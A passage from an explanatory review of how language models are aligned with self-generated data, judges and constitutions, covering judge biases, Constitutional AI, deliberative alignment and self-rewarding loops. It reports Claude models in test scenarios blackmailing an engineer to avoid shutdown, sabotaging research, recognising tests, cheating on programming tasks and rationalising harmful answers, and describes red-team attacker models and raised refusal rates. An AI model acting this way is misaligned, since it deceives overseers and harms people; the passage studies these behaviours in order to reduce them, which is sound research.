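In the earlier worked example, with $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratios of +2 and −1 give implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1.

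Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt and paired the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. On 500 pairs of the policy's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6 per cent for one trained on 555,000 preference pairs. These figures measure agreement with another model's judgement.

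The implicit reward strongly favoured longer answers. Chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length, and set $\alpha$ to bring the average difference close to zero (−21 characters). This correction accounted for nearly all the benefit. When they trained on generated pairs alone, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7 to 13.3 per cent without the penalty, and to 18.9 per cent with it. Doubling the penalty reduced the win rate to 14.4 per cent. The method also depends on the first DPO training, and Chen and colleagues warn that a poor implicit reward can make the procedure collapse.

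### Agreement among samples and confidence

For a question with one short answer, a developer can sample several responses and treat the most common answer as correct. If nine independent samples are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. If that probability is 0.4 and the wrong samples all give the same answer, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time. Voting therefore reinforces the model's most common answer, which helps on questions it usually gets right but does harm on common misconceptions.

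Rewarding the model's own certainty has a similar weakness, since a confident falsehood gets the same reward as a confident truth. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, object that such a method can't be used to train for any goal except certainty. Neither signal fits most alignment prompts well, because good advice about the novel, for example, could take many forms, and the model's most common answer might be flattery.

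### Checking answers with a program

Code can check some instructions exactly, such as a word limit, a required heading or a valid file format. In mathematics, it can extract the final answer and compare it with a known one. Rentschler and Roberts compared this kind of check with a judge-based reward by training a small Qwen model on GSM8K twice. The first run gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer. The second used the log-probability that the model itself would reply "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent in both runs, although the second had no access to the correct answers. With much longer training, the model in the second run collapsed.

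A program can check only the parts of a request that someone has expressed in code, so an answer can meet a 100-word limit and still be useless. The code can also test for the wrong thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system that accepted a quotation only if at least half of all the words in it and a reference quotation appeared in both. A model that quoted only the 18 words that mattered from a 40-word reference would score 0.45 and fail. In another of Wahi's systems, a faulty prompt produced output that the program could not read, so the program silently recorded a middling score of 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the faulty prompt.

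### How often judges are right

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Their tests included MT-Bench, which records expert human preferences, and JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. Besides raw agreement they report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

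| Judge | Human preferences: raw | Kappa | Verified answers: raw | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 |

All 21 judges score between 79 and 85 per cent on agreement with human preferences, so Llama 3.3 looks as good as Claude Opus 4.6. On verified answers, Llama's score is much closer to chance. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could easily miss this difference. The test may also understate how well some of the newer models can judge, because the researchers switched off their built-in reasoning.

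Chance can explain only part of the large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels (first, second and tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. If so, the judges often pick a winner when people saw a tie.

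Agreement among LLM judges is even weaker evidence. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested 42 judges on material in eight languages from two Indic benchmarks. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 to 66 per cent as much as people agreed with one another. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

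Tuning a judge's prompt on a few examples can make the judge look more accurate than it is. Wahi adjusted a prompt until the judge's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, exactly matched the reference scores for 80 per cent of 15 software directories. With the same prompt, the judge matched 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, as Wahi's account implies, it matched only about 41 per cent of the other 39. But senior engineers had scored only the 15, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest, so the drop combines overfitting with a change of labeller. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric had brought no improvement, but making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the match from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent, or from 23 directories to 28.

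### Random and systematic error

Two judges with the same accuracy can teach very different things. Let $t$ be +1 if the first answer in a pair is truly better and −1 if the second is, and let $s$ be the judge's label. If the judge errs at random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs, its average label is

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid t]=(1-\varepsilon)\,t-\varepsilon\,t=(1-2\varepsilon)\,t.$$

With 20 per cent random errors, the preference signal shrinks from $t$ to $0.6\,t$ but keeps its direction. The errors average out over many pairs, so roughly $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$ times as much data makes up for them.

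A judge that always chooses the longer answer will be 80 per cent accurate on a dataset where the longer answer happens to be better in 80 per cent of pairs.

| | Judge with random errors | Judge that favours length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average signal, all pairs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Signal where the longer answer is better | 0.6 | 1 |
| Signal where the shorter answer is better | 0.6 | −1 |
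| Accuracy of a majority of nine votes | 98% | 80% |

These judges can't be distinguished by overall accuracy. More data from the second judge only teaches the policy more clearly to write longer answers. That judge's accuracy would also fall during training, because once the policy has learned to pad its answers, the longer answer in a pair is no longer usually better.

The same arithmetic applies to yes-or-no rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures noise by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (FP) and the share of right answers that it rejects (FN). On average, the reward for a right answer is then $1-\mathrm{FN}-\mathrm{FP}$ higher than for a wrong one. When both rates are 20 per cent, the difference is again 0.6, and if they add up to more than 1, training favours wrong answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports the prediction that noise mainly slows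 learning as long as the rewards remain informative. It also notes that model judges' errors are neither uniform nor independent.

Wahi's code-quality judge made systematic errors. It gave a robustness score of 4 out of 5 to a program that leaked memory until it crashed, and praised the program's conventional names. A human expert gave the same program 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library with working passwords written into the code. Asking such a judge nine times would probably produce the same praise each time.

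### Measured biases and tested corrections

Bias from answer order is the easiest to detect, because anyone can swap the two answers and ask again. Lee and colleagues found that their largest labeller chose the same position both times on 18 per cent of pairs, and their smallest on 56 per cent. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the first answer's win rate was between 0.2 and 19.2 percentage points away from 50 per cent. The most biased judge, Qwen 3 8B, was also almost perfectly consistent when asked the same question again, so repeating a question without swapping the answers does not reveal order bias.

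*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in four older families of open models, whose verdicts reversed on 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Random error cannot explain this. If a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ each time, two independent verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. The standard correction is to judge both orders and average the results. This cancels the preference for a position, but it also turns every reversed pair into a tie, which erases any real preference in those pairs.

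Length seems to affect some kinds of label more than others. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge, though they used only one prompt template and warn against generalising. The implicit reward needed the explicit length penalty that Chen and colleagues added. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows that judges rely more on length than humans do when rating verbosity. The judges' ratings correlated with the number of words or characters at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

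A judge's preference for its own text is harder to measure, since a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared only answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. Across 20 models, the more capable ones did not show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time, instead of overall, reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

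Much of this bias may come from writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not remove the stylistic cues in ordinary answers.

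Judges also favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges. With the answers held fixed in this way, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others would have been misleading, giving a bias of 16 points for Qwen, because its answers were strong, and almost none for Yi, because its answers were weak. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

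A panel with one judge from each family spreads this bias more evenly. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes. But a panel cannot remove a bias that all its members share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining judges moved the result towards the judges' common view rather than the human one.

Preference leakage occurs when the model that produced the training data is related to the model that later judges the trained policy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of the same small model on answers from different large ones, then had each large model judge the results. Their score compares the win rate $w_{\text{own}}$ that a trained model receives from its own data source with the rate $w_{\text{other}}$ that it receives from the other judge:

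$$\frac{w_{\text{own}}-\bar w}{\bar w},\qquad \bar w=\frac{w_{\text{own}}+w_{\text{other}}}{2},$$

averaged over the two trained models. Win rates of 60 and 40 per cent would give a score of 20 per cent. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as sources and judges, the score was 23.6 per cent. It fell to 8.9 per cent when the judge was a different model from the same series as the source, and to 2.8 per cent for an older series from the same company. The effect was not universal, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none as a pair.

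The judges could not reliably recognise answers from the models trained on their data, so asking them to flag those answers would not help. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. But on a separate test with human labels, neither paraphrasing nor warning the judge about the bias helped. Contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores using held-out examples, worked best on that test. It reduced the excess of errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

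In the most relevant experiment for preference-based loops, the large models only labelled pairs of answers for DPO, instead of writing the answers. Leakage was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for supervised fine-tuning on their text. A policy apparently picks up much less of a model's style from its labels than from its text, but a developer who uses related models to label the data and to measure progress will still tend to overstate the gain.

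## How is a written statement of values turned into training data?

A developer can take the criteria for judging a model's answers from a single document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic calls such a document a constitution, and OpenAI calls it a model specification. A language model can use the document at every stage of the loop to write prompts that make a principle hard to follow, answer them while referring to the principle, and rank the answers by how well they follow it.

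### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the approach at Anthropic. They began with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not harmless, and wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. The first stage used these principles to improve the model's answers:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
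2. Using a principle drawn at random, it criticises its answer, for instance because hacking the network invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the fault.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new principles until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions.

People had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated another 140,335 from examples. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still generally improved the responses. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique.

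In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model compared them using a randomly chosen principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and gave a soft label, meaning a probability that each answer was better. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

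Crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, with little loss of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the people who provided the older labels had probably favoured evasion. With too much training, the new model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, and needed no new human labels.

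### Giving the model the text, then taking it away

In Constitutional AI, the model learns from answers and labels that the principles helped to produce, not from the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this as a weakness, because the model has to work out the standards from examples. OpenAI's alternative trains reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The developer puts the relevant part of a safety specification into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The model reasons about the specification and answers, and a reward model with access to the same specification filters the results. The developer then deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, chains of thought and answers.

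The model now has to produce reasoning without the text in its prompt that it first wrote with the text there. This is called context distillation. Reinforcement learning follows, using the same reward model. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at answering harmless requests. But these models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the method.

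In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic said that Claude itself uses the constitution to make many kinds of training data, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses.

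Claude also had some part in writing the constitution. Anthropic asked earlier versions of the model for feedback, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the most detailed public account of how Anthropic makes such data and how well they work. They studied agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

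The researchers mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI, when it faced an unfamiliar situation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The researchers mainly measured how often a model misbehaved, on average, in three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a model a tempting opportunity to do wrong. In these three, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the opportunity, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered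 the rate only to 15 per cent.

The researchers then added an instruction about values to the system prompt while the model was answering, and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, follow established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. With the instruction, the model more often reasoned about the ethics of the situation instead of just not misbehaving. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, so the stated reasons most likely caused the difference, although the instruction may also have changed the responses in other ways. The model gave these reasons in its visible answer because the researchers had switched off its separate reasoning.

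The "difficult advice" dataset was even more efficient, though it looked much less like the test. In these conversations the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma, typically a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant has no tools and only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot data.

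| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answered with the best values instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

### The difficult advice pipeline

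Kutasov and colleagues made the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response, using a system prompt that encourages agreement with the constitution.
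6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

To get enough variety, the model first lists principles from the constitution, then several types of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each type. The prompt review looks for signs of artificial text, such as users who introduce themselves by name or give more background than a real person would.

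In one of the resulting conversations, a security architect for a power grid describes attacks that move faster than human analysts. Automated defences need human approval to affect more than 10 per cent of the network's capacity, and the architect asks how far to raise that limit. The response gives no number. It includes a question about what caused an earlier automated outage, suggests automatic action only for measures that are easy to reverse, and leaves the decision to the company's operations staff and leadership.

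The researchers then tested the pipeline with individual steps removed. Without the prompt rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 2 per cent of the time, which was within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate. Without the response rewrite, the rate was 19 per cent, close to that of Sonnet 4 before this training. Kutasov and colleagues call this a nineteenfold difference, which implies a rate of about 1 per cent for the full pipeline, although their introduction says the advice data reduced misalignment to zero.

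Almost all the benefit therefore depended on one editing step, in which the model compared its draft with the constitution. The model already had a constitutional instruction in its prompt when it wrote the first drafts. A similar instruction had been enough for the honeypot data, but not for the advice data. The gain can't have come from a stronger teacher, because the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on data it had written itself. They had avoided the more capable Opus 4 because it was more prone to agentic misalignment.

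Careful, well-written text might improve a model regardless of the values in it. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this in *Constitutional adapters* by running nearly the same pipeline on two documents. Claude Opus 5 generated about 18,000 advice conversations and stories from Claude's constitution, and about as many from a handbook on careful work that contained no values. The researchers used each set to train small add-on modules for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model.

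The constitution modules almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in simulated agent tasks and made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. The handbook modules made it less resistant, so the content of the document mattered. Subtracting the effect of the handbook module from that of the constitution module gave the best overall protection, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

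### Teaching a constitution through documents and stories

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model the content of a constitution through texts that resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. In Kutasov and colleagues' version, Claude lists about a hundred types of document, splits them into several thousand subtypes and drafts documents for each. A new instance of Claude rewrites each draft, and a final step scores the documents and filters out the weak ones. The instructions allow documents that criticise the constitution but forbid invented facts about the outside world, because the trained model might repeat them. After training a base model on the documents, the researchers fine-tune it briefly on ordinary chat so that it can hold a conversation.

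Some of the documents are fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with the constitution. A story can describe the character's reasons and inner state, which an ordinary chat transcript rarely does. Many show good "mental health", such as the AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The stories do not target blackmail or the other honeypots.

A large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The 19 per cent figure covers only the blackmail test, so it isn't comparable with the 22 per cent average for Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues say most of their experiments used Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. In a related experiment, over 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced blackmail from more than 60 to 25 per cent. That is a hundred times as much text as the advice data.

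Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same content in chat form. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models get most of their knowledge from documents, whereas questions and answers about unfamiliar facts may teach them that the assistant makes things up. They also found that models that recalled more of the constitution blackmailed less, which suggests that the models were not only memorising the text. Even so, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's summary, an October 2025 study of implanted facts also found that this kind of training only sometimes produces genuine beliefs.

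Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences. The affordability copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on politics.

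Li and colleagues trained models on a combination of documents and example conversations. In tests of agentic misalignment, this reduced the average misbehaviour rate from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B. A method modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent respectively. With enough example conversations, however, that method did equally well on Qwen3-32B, so the advantage of documents may be largest when other alignment data are scarce.

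### What survives later reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits last by running reinforcement learning on four versions of a Haiku-class model. One had received only generic fine-tuning, and the other three had first learned the constitution from documents. These three kept their advantage in the honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated audit, and they continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents had.

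Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later rewards conflict with a constitution. They taught a constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, using documents, context distillation and reinforcement learning with a judge. Then they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, against 82 per cent for a model without that training. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts kept the rate to 65 per cent.

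More of the training's effect survived in behaviour that the new rewards didn't target. After a separate run that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks, but they still cheated only about half as often as the other model on unrelated text tasks. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' statement that they don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

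Studies disagree about how much it helps to give reasons for the rules. Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind a specification reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its rules to justify harm, from 20 to 2 per cent. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions with and without reasons. But their reason was an odd one, that following the rules serves American interests, and they trained only one model per constitution. It is also possible that reasons help a model apply its rules to new situations but do little against a reward for breaking them.

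### Training data that resembles the evaluation

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypot data improved scores on the honeypot tests but did not reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits, which look for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. A developer who trains this way loses a test that used to reveal the problem, while most of the problem remains. The researchers recommend against this approach for broad problems, but still consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak.

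Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on honeypot data. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no honeypot training. The advice data gave the best overall result on an older version of the automated audit, ahead of even the larger honeypot set.

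A model may also learn to recognise tests. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic found internal features in Sonnet 4.5 that responded to how artificial the blackmail scenario was. Suppressing such features increased misbehaviour in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Alexa Pan argues that this recognition made Sonnet 4.5 look better in alignment tests than it otherwise would have. Anthropic also found that the recognition grew stronger during training. Honeypot data could have contributed by showing the model what a test looks like, but these findings don't separate the effect of that data from the effect of the rest of the training.

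Training data can be made more varied without making it resemble the evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary harmlessness prompts and added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Reinforcement learning on these expanded prompts improved honeypot scores slightly but significantly faster than training on the original ones.

### SpecAlign

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Specalign*, developed a method for companies that need to adapt an existing model to their own specification, or to a new version of it. It produces preference pairs directly from the rules:

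1. A model tags each rule by topic, by whether it encourages or forbids something, and by the stage of answering to which it applies.
2. A program samples 8 to 13 varied rules and ranks them, so that there is an order of priority when they conflict.
3. A planner model designs a way to provoke a violation, using examples of earlier successes.
4. An attacker model sends prompts to a defender model for up to five turns, while a judge checks each answer against the rules.
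5. If the defender breaks a rule, its answer becomes the rejected response. The model that is to be trained answers the same prompt with the rules in view, and this becomes the chosen response.

After each success, the attacker and defender swap roles, which is meant to keep the attacks varied. GPT-5.2 yielded few pairs as the defender because it rarely broke the rules, so the researchers chose a model from the GLM family instead. Each pair cost about four cents.

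Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of rules from OpenAI's specification, with 277 to 720 pairs for each set. They combined DPO on these pairs with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, then used GPT-4o-mini to score how well new answers followed the rules.

| Model | Mean compliance before | Mean compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
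| gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance rose for all ten sets of rules on all three models. The scores rose by about 0.02 to 0.23 in absolute terms and by 1.8 to 26.9 per cent in relative terms. The paper calls the percentages absolute gains, but its results show that they are relative. The gains did not come simply from refusing more requests, since the models answered more of the harmless requests in one benchmark and refused no more, or only slightly more, in another. Most of the safety and capability scores are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the researchers used only 59 prompts for each of those tests, so small differences in these scores mean little.

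### Can a misreading pass into the training data?

In all these methods, a model interprets the document, and the same model or another one learns from that interpretation. Suppose a constitution asks for both honesty and compassion, and the model takes compassion to require praise. It will rewrite honest advice about the sister's dull novel as flattery, and it will do the same in thousands of other conversations. A judge with the same interpretation will approve the results.

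Models interpret the same specification differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification. The three models' judgments agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. In one case, Gemini rated an answer that pushed back against the user's request as compliant, citing a principle about acting like a conscientious employee. Claude rated it as non-compliant because the user had only asked the model to transform some text, which the specification allows.

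The document itself is sometimes flawed. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that an instruction to assume good intentions often conflicts with safety rules. But they designed their requests to bring values into conflict, so agreement is probably higher on everyday requests.

Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Anthropic's reward model to select honeypot transcripts. The results were even worse than with the filter that had lowered misbehaviour to 15 per cent. They believe the reward model, like Claude at the time, was bad at identifying proper behaviour in those situations.

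Later training can also distort how a model interprets its rules. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers, 92 per cent of such answers from the constitution-trained models included an argument that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent from the model without constitution training. A developer who used such a model to rewrite the next round's responses could build its narrower version of the rules into the data, although the experiment did not test this.

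Human review is the most direct safeguard, and Wang and colleagues call it indispensable for SpecAlign. At 250 words a minute, and three words for every four tokens, a person would need about 150 hours to read the 3 million tokens of advice data, and 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, to read 300 million tokens of documents. Reviewers of a large set can therefore read only a sample, but that should still expose a common misreading, such as treating flattery as compassion.

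Some problems may not be visible in the text. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 generated records of an agent using tools, some of which included harmful actions. In a later test, the model leaked confidential information in 24.9 per cent of cases, up from 4.6 per cent. Removing every harmful action from the records before training made almost no difference; the rate was still 24.6 per cent. When the generating model wrote harmless records from the start, the rate was 15.5 per cent. These figures come from a single test prompt, so their exact size is uncertain, but they suggest that deleting the bad parts of a dataset is less effective than generating it again.

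The choice of generating model also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records behind the 15.5 per cent figure, and harmless records for the same tasks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a rate of 11.0 per cent. As another precaution, a developer could have a different model review the data, because it may not share the first model's misreading. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the two models would often disagree, and people could check the disputed cases. The review would still miss any error that both models make.

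Held-out audits examine the trained model's behaviour, so they can reveal problems that nobody noticed in the training data. However, the auditor also has to interpret what good behaviour means. In some of Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 conducted the audit conversations using new scenarios, but Claude Opus 5 both wrote the training data and judged the conversations. If Opus 5 had misread the constitution, the same misreading could have shaped the training data and then raised the audit score. An audit would be more likely to detect such a misreading if people, or a model from another developer, decided in advance what counted as a failure.

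## How does a complete loop run, and what does each round gain?

Most pipelines that turn a constitution into training data run once. When a loop repeats, each round can build on earlier gains or mistakes. Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding, SynPO and SAO are four such loops, and all have published win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

### Self-Rewarding: one model answers and judges

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B and ran three rounds. Round 1 consists only of step 1 below, and rounds 2 and 3 each run the remaining steps.

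1. Fine-tune the base model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection, and on 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer.
2. Have a separate model, Llama 2-Chat, write new prompts by the Self-Instruct method.
3. Sample four answers to each prompt from the current policy.
4. Have the same policy score each answer from 0 to 5, with a short justification. Repeat this three times and average the scores.
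5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if they tie.
6. Train the policy on the pairs with DPO and return to step 2.

The prompt writer and the scoring instructions stay fixed, but the judge changes in every round because the same parameters produce the answers and the scores.

Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written judgements. The researchers therefore had a fine-tuned model score the ranked answers and explain its scores. They kept the judgements that agreed with the human rankings.

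| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supervised, on the seed data | DPO on 3,964 pairs | DPO on 6,942 pairs |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judge improved in rounds 2 and 3 without any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it judged better because the model had become better at following instructions, including the instruction to judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for loops of this kind. But most of the judge's skill came from people. A model trained only on the human-written answers agreed with the human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. Adding the judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training raised it by another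 3.0.

The win rates are harder to interpret because the responses more than doubled in length and the figures aren't adjusted for it. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, members of the research team also found that the model's advantage over one with only supervised training was larger in later rounds. On tests with fixed answers, though, the model's scores fell slightly between rounds 1 and 3, from 57.5 to 53.1 on a set of hard science questions and from 60.3 to 57.7 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They ran no safety evaluation.

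The loop also relied on more outside help than its name suggests. The prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already trained for alignment using over a million human annotations. During each DPO run, the researchers used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare successive versions of the policy and decide when to stop.

### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

Self-Rewarding improves the judge only as a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, trained it directly by having the model judge its own judgements. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned, and first trained it on the Open Assistant judging examples. Each of the four rounds then ran as follows:

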